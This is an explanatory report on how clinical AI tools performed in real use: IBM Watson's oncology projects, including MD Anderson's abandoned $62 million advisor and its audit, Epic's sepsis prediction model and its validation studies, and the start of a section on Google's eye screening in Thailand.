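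Norden's slides include a blunter opinion from a doctor at Jupiter, who told IBM's executives that the product was "a piece of s—". The doctor said the hospital had "bought it for marketing" and in the hope that IBM would achieve its vision, and couldn't use Watson for most cases. This is one unnamed doctor, quoted secondhand by reporters from a slide, so the opinion can't stand for customers in general. But it is a plausible explanation of one purchase, because the hospital could gain from advertising Watson whether or not its oncologists learned anything from it. IBM charged between $200 and $1,000 per patient, depending on how many Watson products a hospital bought, regardless of whether the advice changed a treatment.

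IBM had strong reasons to sell Watson early. Its revenue had fallen for 21 quarters in a row by September 2017, and it was counting on Watson for growth. Martin Kohn, a former chief medical scientist at IBM Research, told Lohr that he had recommended starting with something narrow, such as predicting whether a patient would react badly to a particular drug. He said he was told that he didn't understand.

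### How it ended

A separate Watson project at MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston had already collapsed when Norden gave his presentations. Lohr reports that IBM discontinued Watson for Genomics, a related product, at the end of 2020 and also shelved Watson for Oncology. By then IBM had spent more than $4 billion buying companies that held medical data, billing records and diagnostic images on hundreds of millions of patients.

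In January 2022 IBM agreed to sell much of what remained of Watson Health to Francisco Partners, an investment firm. The sale included data sets, a drug reference and imaging software (Francisco Partners, 2022). *IBM to sell Watson Health assets to private equity firm* (Ridley, 2022) gives the reported price as more than $1 billion. IBM kept the core Watson technology.

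## MD Anderson's Oncology Expert Advisor: a $62 million project abandoned

MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston, part of the University of Texas, began a Watson project in 2012, at about the same time as Memorial Sloan Kettering. The hospital wanted the software, called the Oncology Expert Advisor, to read a patient's chart, suggest treatments and clinical trials, and make the hospital's expertise available to cancer doctors elsewhere. By September 2016 the project had cost $62.1 million, and the system was not in clinical use.

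### What the system was for

In a 2014 abstract, *MD Anderson's Oncology Expert Advisor Powered by IBM Watson*, the project team described software that would condense coded data and free-text notes into a running summary of a patient's case. It would suggest treatments by weighing the patient's details against guidelines, published research and MD Anderson's expertise, and match the patient to trials at the hospital. It would also warn of side effects and help researchers find groups of similar patients.

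IBM said in Scientific American that the Oncology Expert Advisor was separate from Watson for Oncology. The New York doctors who trained Watson for Oncology relied heavily on invented patients, whereas MD Anderson's team loaded 400 cases of real past patients, so synthetic cases can't explain what went wrong in Houston. The two systems' labels were more alike, because the Houston team judged a suggestion by whether it matched what MD Anderson's own doctors had decided.

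Most of the intended users worked outside MD Anderson. *Meeting of the U. T. System Board of Regents* (2014), the agenda papers for the university's governing board, gives the ultimate goal as a tool for most cancers that doctors in community practices would use too. These doctors would learn of MD Anderson's discoveries sooner, and the hospital would get data on their patients in return. The same papers, written 20 months into the project, state that someone still had to establish whether doctors outside specialist centres would be willing to use the tool.

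### From contract to abandonment

MD Anderson signed its first contract with IBM in June 2012 and extended it 12 times, according to CIO, a magazine for technology managers. The project was part of the Moon Shots Program, which the hospital's president, Ronald DePinho, had launched that year to cut deaths from eight types of cancer. DePinho's wife, the genomics researcher Lynda Chin, led the project.

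The team started with the myelodysplastic syndromes, a group of bone-marrow disorders, and added five types of leukaemia after eight months. This timing fits the regents' approval of a contract on 13 February 2013. Live testing of the leukaemia version began on 1 October, and the hospital and IBM presented the project later that month at a news conference, which The Texas Tribune (2013) covered. In November, MD Anderson's post for patients, *The future of cancer treatment and research* (2013), announced that doctors would soon use the system and that the hospital hoped to extend it to all its clinics.

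In February 2014 the hospital asked the regents for up to $15 million of donated money. It wanted to hire an outside firm to test the tool in a few community practices, and named Banner Health in Phoenix as one possible partner. The project added lung cancer about a year later. In April 2015 Chin left for a post at the University of Texas System, the hospital's parent body. MD Anderson replaced its electronic health record during 2016, and IBM ended its support for the pilot and demonstration systems on 1 September of that year.

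Accounts differ on who ended the partnership. Ars Technica, a technology news site, writes that IBM withdrew, while STAT's reporters say the hospital cancelled it in February 2017. MD Anderson said it had put the project on hold and was inviting competitive bids, and that IBM was free to submit one. DePinho resigned soon after the audit of the project came out. CIO attributes his resignation to the fallout from the project, but he had faced other controversies for years.

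IBM received about $39 million and the consulting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) nearly $23 million. PwC was supposed to write a business plan for the product and connect it to the hospital's databases. These payments account for the whole $62 million, so the total seems to exclude MD Anderson's own staff time. IBM stood to earn much more if the system went into use. *More Trainwreck Thoughts*, a scathing blog post by Dinsmore, quotes a contract clause that would then have given IBM about a third of the value the hospital derived from Watson, and at least $450,000 a month.

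### What the auditors found

The University of Texas System published its audit on 31 January 2017. The auditors examined six purchases that MD Anderson had made without competition, worth $51.4 million, or about five-sixths of the project's cost. Two of the six lacked the required formal justification and approval. In another case, Chin signed a contract change without the authority to do so. She told Xconomy, in *UT's Lynda Chin Responds to Flap Over MD Anderson and Watson Project*, that her signature was "genuinely a mistake" and that the hospital quickly corrected it.

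Some fees were just below the amount that required the regents' approval. CIO writes that the hospital spent almost all of the money without that approval, but this is hard to reconcile with the board's papers, which record that it approved the IBM contract in 2013. Dinsmore adds that the board approved the external phase in 2014. The hospital also spent gifts that donors had promised but not yet paid, which left the project with a deficit of $11.59 million.

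For anyone interested in specifications, the most serious finding was that MD Anderson paid invoices whether or not the contractors had provided the services. Chin called this inaccurate and said her team had reviewed the work before paying for it. She said the work differed from the contract only because innovation projects change over 18 months. The university's chancellor, William McRaven, agreed that shifting goals had often made the original terms moot. But he wrote that the incomplete records made it "impossible to determine whether or not the revised milestones were met".

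McRaven's reply means that nobody could check whether IBM and PwC delivered, but it doesn't establish that either failed to. Targets can reasonably change during a project like this one, but if the new ones aren't written down, a reviewer can't tell a change of plan from a missed deadline.

### Research or information technology?

Chin did not take the project through MD Anderson's usual process for approving and overseeing information technology. She argued that it was research, telling Xconomy, "It's an experiment." She also pointed out that the hospital's chief information officer, his deputy and the chief technology officer had all taken part in weekly meetings. If they thought their policies applied, she said, they should have said so. In a written reply to the auditors, she questioned their objectivity.

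Her argument has some merit. According to Ars Technica, the hospital's rules were unclear about when the technology department had to be involved. The Cancer Letter's *Is it research or run-of-the-mill IT?* (2017) treated how to classify AI systems as an open question raised by the audit.

Even if the project was research, an experiment normally has a protocol stating in advance which result would count as success, which is close to what McRaven could not find. Attending a weekly meeting also doesn't oblige anyone to approve or refuse a plan, as a formal review does. A manager who objected would have been opposing the president's wife over part of his flagship programme, although no account shows that anybody kept quiet for that reason.

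### What the audit left alone

The auditors wrote that their report was not "an opinion on the scientific basis or functional capabilities of the system", which an outside consultant was reviewing separately. They also did not examine project management or software development. Press reports often quoted a harsher line, that the system "is not ready for human investigational or clinical use", but this is a term of the hospital's agreement with IBM, not the auditors' verdict.

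IBM used the audit inconsistently. *IBM Watson Lost MD Anderson, but Has Plenty of Momentum* quotes an IBM statement stressing that the auditors had assessed procurement, not the system's value. The statement then cited the same audit as evidence that Watson had achieved 90% accuracy in lung cancer, and Engadget (2017) repeated the figure as an audit finding. The auditors had only reported what oncology staff told them, which was that an internal pilot had reached "near 90 percent" and that the system needed significant updating before further testing. Without the number of patients and a definition of a correct answer, the figure can't be compared with any other.

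### The published results

In the 2014 abstract, the system's suggestions for standard treatment in 200 leukaemia cases were 82.6% accurate, judged against MD Anderson doctors' decisions. This figure measures agreement with one hospital's doctors, so it has the same weakness as the Watson for Oncology studies.

The team also reported a false positive rate of 2.9%, meaning wrong answers given with high confidence, and a false negative rate of 0.4%, meaning right answers given with low confidence. Together, these rates are far below the 17.4% of suggestions that missed the benchmark. Presumably most of the remainder were wrong answers given with low confidence, which a doctor would have had some reason to distrust.

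IBM told BioWorld that it was working with MD Anderson to publish the pilot's outcomes. The project's main paper, *Applying Artificial Intelligence to Address the Knowledge Gaps in Cancer Care*, came out in 2018 and used the past records of about 1,000 patients. It measures recall, the share of correct items that the software finds, and precision, the share of the items it lists that are correct. The F1 score combines the two and is high only when both are.

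| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Finding facts that don't depend on time, such as the diagnosis | F1 of 90–96% |
| Finding facts that do, such as the history of treatments | F1 of 63–65% |
| Suggesting approved treatments | Recall 99.9%, precision 88% |
| Screening for suitable clinical trials | Recall 97.9%, precision 96.9% |

The second row is the worrying one, because the right next drug for a cancer patient often depends on which drugs she has already had, and in what order. If recall and precision were about equal, the software missed more than a third of the time-dependent facts, and more than a third of those it listed were wrong.

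Yet doctors seem to have liked the summaries best. In June 2015 Koichi Takahashi, a leukaemia specialist at MD Anderson, told the Washington Post that Watson's ability to put together a patient's history was "amazing" and that "He beats me". A colleague, Candida Vitale, said that nobody could assemble so much information even by working all night. These are only two opinions, given to a newspaper by doctors at a hospital that was promoting the system. Still, both praised help with a tedious step, much as QMR's builders would have expected, and not the treatment advice. A summary with errors in its dates can still save a doctor time, but the doctor has to check it to avoid being misled.

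### The new record system

The team had run its leukaemia and lung pilots on ClinicStation, MD Anderson's old electronic health record. In 2016 the hospital switched to Epic, and nobody adapted the Oncology Expert Advisor to it. The Advisor began by reading the patient's chart, so without a connection to Epic it had no current patients to advise on. Watson for Oncology could keep working after such a change, because a nurse could type in the patient's details. The Advisor's drug protocols and trial listings had also gone out of date. Oncology staff told the auditors that the hospital would have to connect the system to Epic and update the protocols and listings before pilot testing could resume.

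The switch may not have ended the project; the system may have stayed unconnected because support was already fading. About a year before it ended support in Houston, IBM had announced a programme with Epic and the Mayo Clinic to link Watson to Epic's records, so the connection was probably feasible. MD Anderson had already spent $62 million and could presumably have paid for it. Chin, the system's main champion, had left more than a year earlier.

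Using the tool in community practices, as planned, would have required new connections anyway, because those practices had their own record systems and the tool had been tested only on ClinicStation.

### Would better oversight have produced a useful tool?

Normal technology governance would probably have put the move to Epic into the project's budget and timetable. Competitive bidding might have lowered the price, and a proper record of milestones would have let managers stop sooner. These steps would have saved money, but it is much less clear that they would have given doctors something they wanted.

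In a passage that Dinsmore quotes, Chin told the auditors that the team could not run outside pilots because of "a lack of engagement or interest". She also blamed the time that compliance and security reviews took. Dinsmore's conclusion that nobody wanted the product is too strong, since no outside doctor had the chance to try it and slow reviews can discourage a willing partner. But the team still did not know whether community doctors would use the tool, two and a half years after that question appeared in the regents' papers. It could have begun to find out in 2012, at little expense, by showing sample summaries to a few dozen of them.

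Other obstacles were technical. Chin told STAT that teaching a machine to read medical records was "a lot harder than anyone thought", and the treatment-history scores support this. She described the shortage of data as a showstopper. The leukaemia pilot had collected information on more than 1,300 newly diagnosed patients, according to MD Anderson's *A revolutionary war against cancer*, but she considered even 10,000 lung cancer patients too few to reveal which subgroups respond to which drugs. The hospital had planned to get more data from the community practices that used the tool, but the tool had to be good to win wide adoption, and it couldn't become as good as promised without the data those practices would provide.

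Organisational pressure helps explain why the project spent so much. It had a powerful sponsor, promised gifts and a leader who could keep it outside the usual checks. No account suggests that money shaped its medical advice, as it did in a pain alert that an opioid maker paid for. Memorial Sloan Kettering's project did reach the market, but oncologists in Copenhagen and Bangkok found much of its advice unsuitable. If MD Anderson had followed every purchasing rule, it might also have finished its system and found that few doctors wanted it.

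## The Epic Sepsis Model: a warning for a condition defined in two ways

The Epic Sepsis Model is a sepsis warning that runs inside Epic Systems' electronic health record, which MD Anderson adopted in 2016. It takes its data straight from the chart, so nobody has to type in a patient's details or build a connection, and hundreds of American hospitals have used it. Its developers worked from real patients' records rather than invented cases, but the first version still did badly in several independent tests, largely because of what they took from those records.

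### Why hospitals want a warning

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, and the patient can deteriorate within hours. American hospitals treat an estimated 1.7 million adults for it each year, according to Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. They cite evidence linking each hour's delay in treatment with a 4% rise in mortality.

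The main treatments for sepsis, antibiotics and intravenous fluids, are ordinary, but knowing who needs them is difficult. Tom Valley, an intensive-care doctor quoted in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), said the symptoms are vague. When a patient arrives with an infection, it can be hard to tell whether to send her home with antibiotics or keep her in intensive care.

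No single test settles whether a patient has sepsis. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers who studied Epic's model, explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that doctors can be certain about sepsis afterwards but often not while it is happening. Anyone training a model therefore has to decide which past patients had sepsis and the hour it began.

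Hospitals also want a warning because federal agencies judge them partly on sepsis. Epic's model was easy to get, since it was part of software they already used.

### How the first version worked

Epic released the first version in 2018. It was a penalised logistic regression, one of the simpler kinds of statistical model. This kind of model multiplies each fact about a patient, such as a heart rate or a blood result, by a fixed weight, adds up the results, and converts the total into an estimate of risk. Epic's model expressed that estimate as a score from 0 to 100. Training finds the weights that best separate past patients who had the condition from those who didn't. A penalty on large weights reduces the effect of chance patterns in the training records.

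Epic developed and tested the model on records of 405,000 patient encounters, which include hospital stays and emergency visits, from three healthcare organisations. The inputs included demographic details, vital signs, laboratory results and medication data. Once installed, the model gave each patient a new score about every 15 minutes. Each hospital chose the score that would trigger an alert. Epic suggested a score between 5 and 8, and Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system, chose 6.

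### A label taken from bills

Epic labeled sepsis cases using billing codes, the diagnoses a hospital reports when it asks an insurer for payment. It set the time of onset as the moment a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests.

Billing codes are convenient because every American hospital has them, but hospitals and departments differ in how they bill for the same illness. Andrew Wong, another of the Michigan researchers, told MedCity News, in *Popular sepsis prediction model works ‘substantially worse’ than claimed, researchers find* (2021), that Epic had in effect trained the model to identify patients who would be billed for sepsis, not those who would meet the clinical criteria. (Another healthcare algorithm ran into similar trouble by using cost as a proxy for illness.)

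The time of onset caused a subtler problem. As Singh put it, the model predicted the sepsis that clinicians had recognised, at the time they recognised it. Suppose a patient becomes septic at noon and nobody notices until six. The label puts the onset at six, so a warning at five counts as an hour early, although it is five hours late. If nobody ever notices, no code appears on the bill, so the patient counts as not having sepsis. Training then pushes the model to give low scores to similar patients, who would benefit most from a warning.

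### Inputs that give away what doctors suspect

The other fault was that the model's inputs included antibiotics. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis in a feverish patient and orders antibiotics. If the model gives antibiotics a positive weight, the patient's next score, fifteen minutes later, rises and may cross the alert threshold. The alert is then correct but gives the doctor no new information.

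Researchers call this label leakage. Antibiotics are the obvious source of leakage, but a doctor who suspects sepsis also orders a blood culture to check for bacteria and a measurement of lactate, which rises when tissues are short of oxygen. Jenna Wiens, a Michigan computer scientist, said her team suspected that some of the model's data "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion that the patient has sepsis".

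She and her co-authors tested the idea in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024), using 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan between 2018 and 2020, of which 3,766 involved sepsis. They evaluated the model three times, each time discarding more of its later predictions. In the strictest test, they kept only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate measurement.

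| Scores included | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Scores before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores before the first sign of treatment as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The result in the first row looks impressive, but it includes scores from patients who already had sepsis. The second row is the usual test, and it still overstates the model's performance because in 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the formal criteria. Without the information from those orders, the model did slightly worse than guessing.

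Leakage explains only part of the drop, because the chart also contains less information early in a stay, which makes any prediction harder. Kamran and colleagues therefore built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no doctors' orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. On a crude reading, the harder task explains more than half of the fall in Epic's score, and reliance on doctors' orders explains the rest. Either way, the score was of almost no use to a doctor still deciding whether to start treatment.

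Hospitals wanted Epic's model for early detection. They could use a simple list of recent orders to tell a nurse covering several wards, who might not otherwise know, that a colleague has started to worry about a patient.

### The 2021 test and Epic's reply

Outsiders took three years to find much of this out. By 2021, 170 Epic customers were using the model. That June, Wong, Singh and others at Michigan published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, which they described as the first independent validation. It covered 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 adults in 2018 and 2019. The researchers replaced Epic's label with clinical criteria close to those of Medicare (the federal insurer for older people) and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). By these criteria, 2,552 of the hospitalisations, or 7%, involved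 sepsis.

The model's AUROC was 0.63. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* gives the range in Epic's own documents as 0.76 to 0.83. At Michigan's threshold, the model raised alerts for 18% of hospitalised patients and still missed two thirds of those with sepsis. About seven in eight flagged patients did not have sepsis.

The model flagged 183 sepsis patients who had not received antibiotics in time, or 7% of all 2,552 cases. Press reports, and the researchers themselves, also wrote that the model caught only 7% of the patients whom clinicians had missed, which misdescribes the figure. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that 60% of the 1,709 patients whom the model missed got timely antibiotics anyway, which leaves about 680 whom both the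 model and the clinicians missed. Clinicians had therefore missed roughly 870 patients in all, and the model flagged about a fifth of them. This is a more respectable result than 7%, although the hospital had to deal with 38 flagged patients for each of the 183.

Epic objected that the researchers had used a hypothetical configuration, without the tuning that should come before real use. In a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic argued that the low threshold would suit a rapid-response team that wanted to flag many patients, while doctors and nurses on the ward would want a higher one. It added that the model would probably have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed.

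The last point is fair, but the argument about thresholds is weak. Michigan's operations committee had chosen a threshold of 6 for its real alerts, which was within Epic's recommended range. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the model would have missed more than the two thirds of sepsis cases it already missed. Changing the threshold also could not have raised the model's AUROC, which was 0.63.

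Singh did not think Epic's analysis was wrong. "We differ in our definition of the onset and timing of sepsis," he said. Epic had tested its model against the kind of label used to train it, and the Michigan researchers had tested it against a different kind, so both sets of figures could be correct. But the two definitions aren't equally useful to a hospital. If onset is defined as the moment when a clinician acts, a test can't show whether the model would have helped the clinician act sooner.

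Later tests of the first version mostly agreed with Michigan's. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) covered 145,885 visits to two Houston emergency departments during 2023. Only 7.6% of the patients with an alert developed sepsis within the next six hours. Among patients who had both an alert and sepsis, half of the alerts came after the sepsis had begun, and the median warning time was zero minutes. A study of nine hospitals, described in the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, found that the model did worse at hospitals where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, which are the hospitals with the most to gain from a good warning.

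### Alert fatigue on the wards

Anand Habib, a San Francisco doctor who co-wrote a commentary on the 2021 study, described a patient of his whose lung disease caused shortness of breath and a rapid heart rate. Two or three times a day, the record system warned that the patient might be septic. Habib thought the warnings distressed the nurses, who had apparently not learned to ignore them and wondered each time whether they were failing the patient.

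The number of alerts could also change without anyone changing the model. Michigan paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020, a few weeks into the COVID-19 pandemic, after nurses reported too many of them. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, checked the nurses' impression against records from four health systems. Between the third week before each system's first COVID-19 case and the third week after it, the share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. The hospitals had cancelled routine operations, so they had 35% fewer patients, but those who remained were sicker. Total alerts rose by 43%.

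The researchers did not measure whether the extra alerts were accurate, and some may have been. Even so, a threshold that produced a tolerable number of alerts in February produced too many in April. Staff at Michigan could switch the alerts off because somebody there was listening to the nurses.

### The second version

Epic released a second version in 2022 and changed most of what critics had complained about. The new model uses gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. This lets the weight of one measurement depend on another, so a fast pulse can count for more in a patient with a low temperature. Hospitals can also retrain the model on their own records.

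The new label is Sepsis-3, an international definition from 2016. Under it, a patient has sepsis if a standard score of organ function worsens by at least two points around the time of a suspected infection. An infection counts as suspected when doctors order a culture and give at least two doses of antibiotics.

This label is better than one taken from bills, but it still depends on what doctors do. A patient whom nobody suspected of having sepsis, and nobody treated for it, can't count as a case. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this limit in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, their test of the new version. Their method can show that the model gives a high score before doctors act, but not that it finds patients whom doctors would have overlooked altogether.

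Their study, published in February 2026, is the largest test of the second version so far. It covered 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had retrained the model on local records. To compare the four systems fairly, the researchers found the threshold at each one that gave a sensitivity of 60%.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
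| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Positive predictive value | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom the model does not flag. On the same patients, the old version had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84 and a positive predictive value of 0.07 to 0.14. The new version performed better at every site and threshold.

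The leak also seems much smaller. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores generated before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the AUROC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. Dutta and colleagues, who tested the new version at Mass General Brigham in Massachusetts, found no drop under Sepsis-3 when they discarded scores generated after the first order for a blood culture or intravenous antibiotics. Discarding scores generated after the first lactate order lowered the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.75, so the model's accuracy may still depend partly on doctors' suspicions.

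The thresholds differed widely. Epic recommends that hospitals start by evaluating a threshold of 25. At Michigan that would catch fewer than 60% of cases, and at Emory it would catch more than 60% but with extra false alarms. A hospital that copied another's setting could get a very different tool from the one it had read about. (Penda Health, a Kenyan clinic chain, later had its clinicians help set the thresholds for its own assistant.)

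The figures also leave out some patients. The new model is unreliable in the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so the researchers excluded patients who became septic during that time. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan, and counting them as misses would lower the model's sensitivity there from 60% to about 42%. Doctors had often begun to act on these cases by then, since the definition requires them to have ordered treatment, but the model could not have helped them act sooner.

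In August 2025, nearly three years after the second version's release, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, and more than 100 organisations were still using the first. This may be partly because retraining takes work. Mass General Brigham's staff matched the model's inputs to their own records and trained it on about 250,000 encounters before testing it.

### More than two definitions

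Moving to Sepsis-3 did not settle what counts as sepsis. Dutta and colleagues ran the new model without showing anyone the scores and compared the results with three official definitions across the same 198,494 encounters.

| Definition | Main use | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Clinical research | 5,832 (2.9%) | 0.89 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public-health surveillance by the CDC | 3,881 (2.0%) | 0.85 |
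| SEP-1 | Medicare's measure of hospital quality | 2,366 (1.2%) | 0.94 |

At least 3,466 of the encounters that count as sepsis under Sepsis-3 don't count under SEP-1. An alert for one of those patients is correct for a researcher using Sepsis-3 but a false alarm for a manager concerned with Medicare's quality measure. The model's AUROC is highest for SEP-1, but a hospital that cares only about SEP-1 would have fewer true cases among its alerts.

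None of these definitions is right for every purpose. Sepsis-3 identifies patients with suspected infections who are likely to do badly, while the CDC's definition is meant for counting cases and tends to select patients who stayed on antibiotics. A doctor at the bedside instead has to decide whether to treat a particular patient now.

### Why a better model still gives mostly false alarms

The Michigan figures show why a model with an AUROC of 0.82 can be wrong about most of the patients it flags. At a prevalence of 4.1%, 41 of every 1,000 patients develop sepsis and 959 don't. With a sensitivity of 0.60, the model flags about 25 of the 41 and misses 16. With a specificity of 0.83, it also flags 17% of the 959, or 163 patients without sepsis. Of the 188 patients flagged, 25 have sepsis, so the positive predictive value is 13%.

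The false alarms outnumber the true ones because there are 23 patients without sepsis for each one with it. Even a small error rate in the larger group produces more alerts than a good success rate in the smaller one. MetroHealth's model raised false alarms far less often, flagging only 4% of patients without sepsis. But sepsis was less than half as common there, so four out of five alerts were still false.

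Kamran and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that a positive predictive value of 60% might be a reasonable balance between useful alerts and alert fatigue. Reaching 60% at Michigan with the same sensitivity would require the specificity to rise from 83% to about 98%. Raising the threshold alone won't achieve this. At Mass General Brigham, the positive predictive value never passed 50%, even at scores that few patients reached.

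Whether 13% is acceptable depends on what happens after an alert. If a nurse spends two minutes checking on eight patients and finds one with early sepsis, most hospitals would consider the time well spent. If all eight get antibiotics, seven have taken drugs they didn't need. The 13% holds only if each patient triggers one check, which isn't the case on a real ward.

### One stay, many scores

Patients at Michigan received a median of 93 scores each, and researchers can evaluate these scores in two ways. At the encounter level, they evaluate each hospital stay as a whole. A stay counts as a detected case if any score crossed the threshold before sepsis began, and as one false alarm if any score crossed it in a patient who never developed sepsis. At the prediction level, they evaluate each score separately, based on whether the patient developed sepsis within a set time, such as the next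 four hours.

The calculation above is at the encounter level. At the prediction level, with the same threshold and a four-hour limit, the positive predictive value at Michigan was about 2%. Staff would need to check 69 alerts to find one patient who became septic within four hours, or 35 to find one who became septic within twelve. At the other three sites, the number of alerts per septic patient ranged from 24 to 60 with the four-hour limit and from 21 to 26 with the twelve-hour limit.

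*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods in 31,951 hospitalisations in the Tufts Medicine system near Boston. The second version had an AUROC of 0.86 and gave 6 false alerts for every true one when evaluated per patient, but an AUROC of 0.62 and 24 false alerts for every true one when evaluated per prediction. Other hospitals have found higher prediction-level AUROCs; Wong and colleagues' figures for twelve hours ranged from 0.75 to 0.85. The Tufts figure is probably lower in part because Tufts had not retrained the model on its own patients.

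A nurse's experience is closer to the prediction level, because she has to decide what to do about an alert when she sees it. In Oregon, a quarter of the model's correct alerts came more than 81 hours before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. Each of these counts as a success at the encounter level. But a nurse who went to the bedside that early probably found nothing wrong, and she had no way to know that the alert would later count as correct.

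Encounter-level scoring suits other decisions, such as whether to put a patient on a watch list for the rest of her stay. Prediction-level scoring can exaggerate the burden of alerts, because few hospitals would let an alert repeat every 15 minutes. Most could silence it for several hours after it first fired. Wong and colleagues calculated that an eight-hour silence would greatly reduce the number of alerts, but most of the remaining ones would still be false.

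When Tuttle and colleagues simulated silencing further alerts for eight hours after one fired, the AUROC fell to 0.53, close to chance. They suggest that patients who later became septic had often set off an earlier false alarm, which suppressed the alert that would have been timely. A hospital could reasonably adopt this rule to protect its nurses from repeated alerts and lose much of the model's warning without noticing.

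### Do patients do better?

The best evidence for Epic's warning comes from MetroHealth's emergency department. Over five months, its staff randomly assigned about 600 patients to standard care with or without the first version's alerts. MetroHealth reports that patients in the alert group got antibiotics sooner and had more days alive and out of hospital. In AJMC's *Using AI to Improve Sepsis-Related Outcomes*, a contributor involved in the work gives much of the credit to the process around the tool. The team had studied each step of the hospital's response to sepsis and everyone who took part in it.

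Random assignment makes this stronger evidence of benefit than any of the accuracy studies, and it counts against dismissing the first version as useless. But the trial was small and took place at one hospital, and other hospitals may not have prepared as carefully. In a study covered by The Hospitalist, a researcher named Burgin found no consistent improvement in the speed of antibiotic treatment at another hospital. Many of the alerts there came after doctors had already placed the order, as one would expect from the leakage problem.

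Dutta and colleagues describe a before-and-after study in which the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital fell by 44% once alerts from the first version began. They don't put much weight on this result. The study used billing codes to identify patients with sepsis, and a campaign against sepsis tends to make staff diagnose milder cases. Including more patients who were unlikely to die lowers the death rate even if treatment doesn't improve.

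SCREEN, a much larger trial, tested electronic sepsis screening with a different system from Epic's. Wards began screening at staggered times, so researchers could compare those that had started with those that hadn't. Critical Care Reviews reports that 3.2% of 29,442 patients on screened wards died in hospital within 90 days, against 3.1% of 30,613 on unscreened ones. After statistical adjustment, screening was linked with a 15% lower risk of death. Adjustment is normal in this kind of trial, because more wards are screening in the later months, when other things may also have changed. Still, the benefit appears only after the adjustment, so it depends on the adjustment being right. Studies of some other sepsis models have also reported better results than Epic's.

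There is less evidence on Epic's second version. Wong and colleagues did not design their study to measure deaths, and Mass General Brigham's clinicians never saw the scores. All four health systems in the February 2026 study had used the old model's alerts before they installed the new one. The researchers would have preferred to run both versions silently side by side, but couldn't because the hospitals had come to depend on the alerts for patient care.

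## Google's eye screening in Thailand: an accurate model that clinics struggled to use

Epic's first sepsis model was easy for hospitals to install but made poor predictions. By contrast, Google's eye-screening system in Thailand could read a clear photograph about as well as a specialist, but clinics often couldn't provide a photograph that it would accept.

The system looks for diabetic retinopathy, in which diabetes damages the small blood vessels of the retina. The vessels leak or become blocked, which can cause blindness. Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy* (2026) estimates that about 30% of people with diabetes have the condition. Early treatment can prevent much of the blindness, but people often notice nothing wrong until late, so health services try to photograph the eyes of everyone with diabetes.

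Thailand has too few doctors to read all these photographs. Raumviboonsuk, Chotcomwongse and colleagues count 1,500 ophthalmologists, including 200 retinal specialists, for about 4.5 million patients with diabetes in *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019). Half of these doctors work in Bangkok. Most of the patients live at least 100 kilometres from the provincial hospitals where ophthalmologists usually practise. In 2013, the health ministry started a national screening programme that aimed to screen 60% of diabetic patients in each region.

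### Waiting for a reading

Screening is free. According to *Longitudinal Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy in a Nationwide Screening Program*, staff take one photograph of each eye without using drops to widen the pupil, and a trained grader in the region decides who should see an ophthalmologist.

At the clinics described in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020), a nurse looked at the photographs first. Most nurses felt able to tell whether an eye was diseased, but not how badly. If the photographs looked normal, the nurse emailed them in a batch that could hold several weeks' worth to an ophthalmologist, who typically replied one or two weeks later. If something looked wrong, some nurses sent the image by instant message and usually heard back within days. So patients whose disease the nurse missed waited longest.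 MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020) reports a maximum wait of 10 weeks.

Google's system was supposed to reduce this to ten minutes. The nurse would upload the photographs, and the patient would learn before going home whether she needed to see a specialist. The nurses also wanted to get better at reading photographs themselves. Some wanted evidence to show to doctors who dismissed their readings, and one told the researchers that the doctors "don't believe us."

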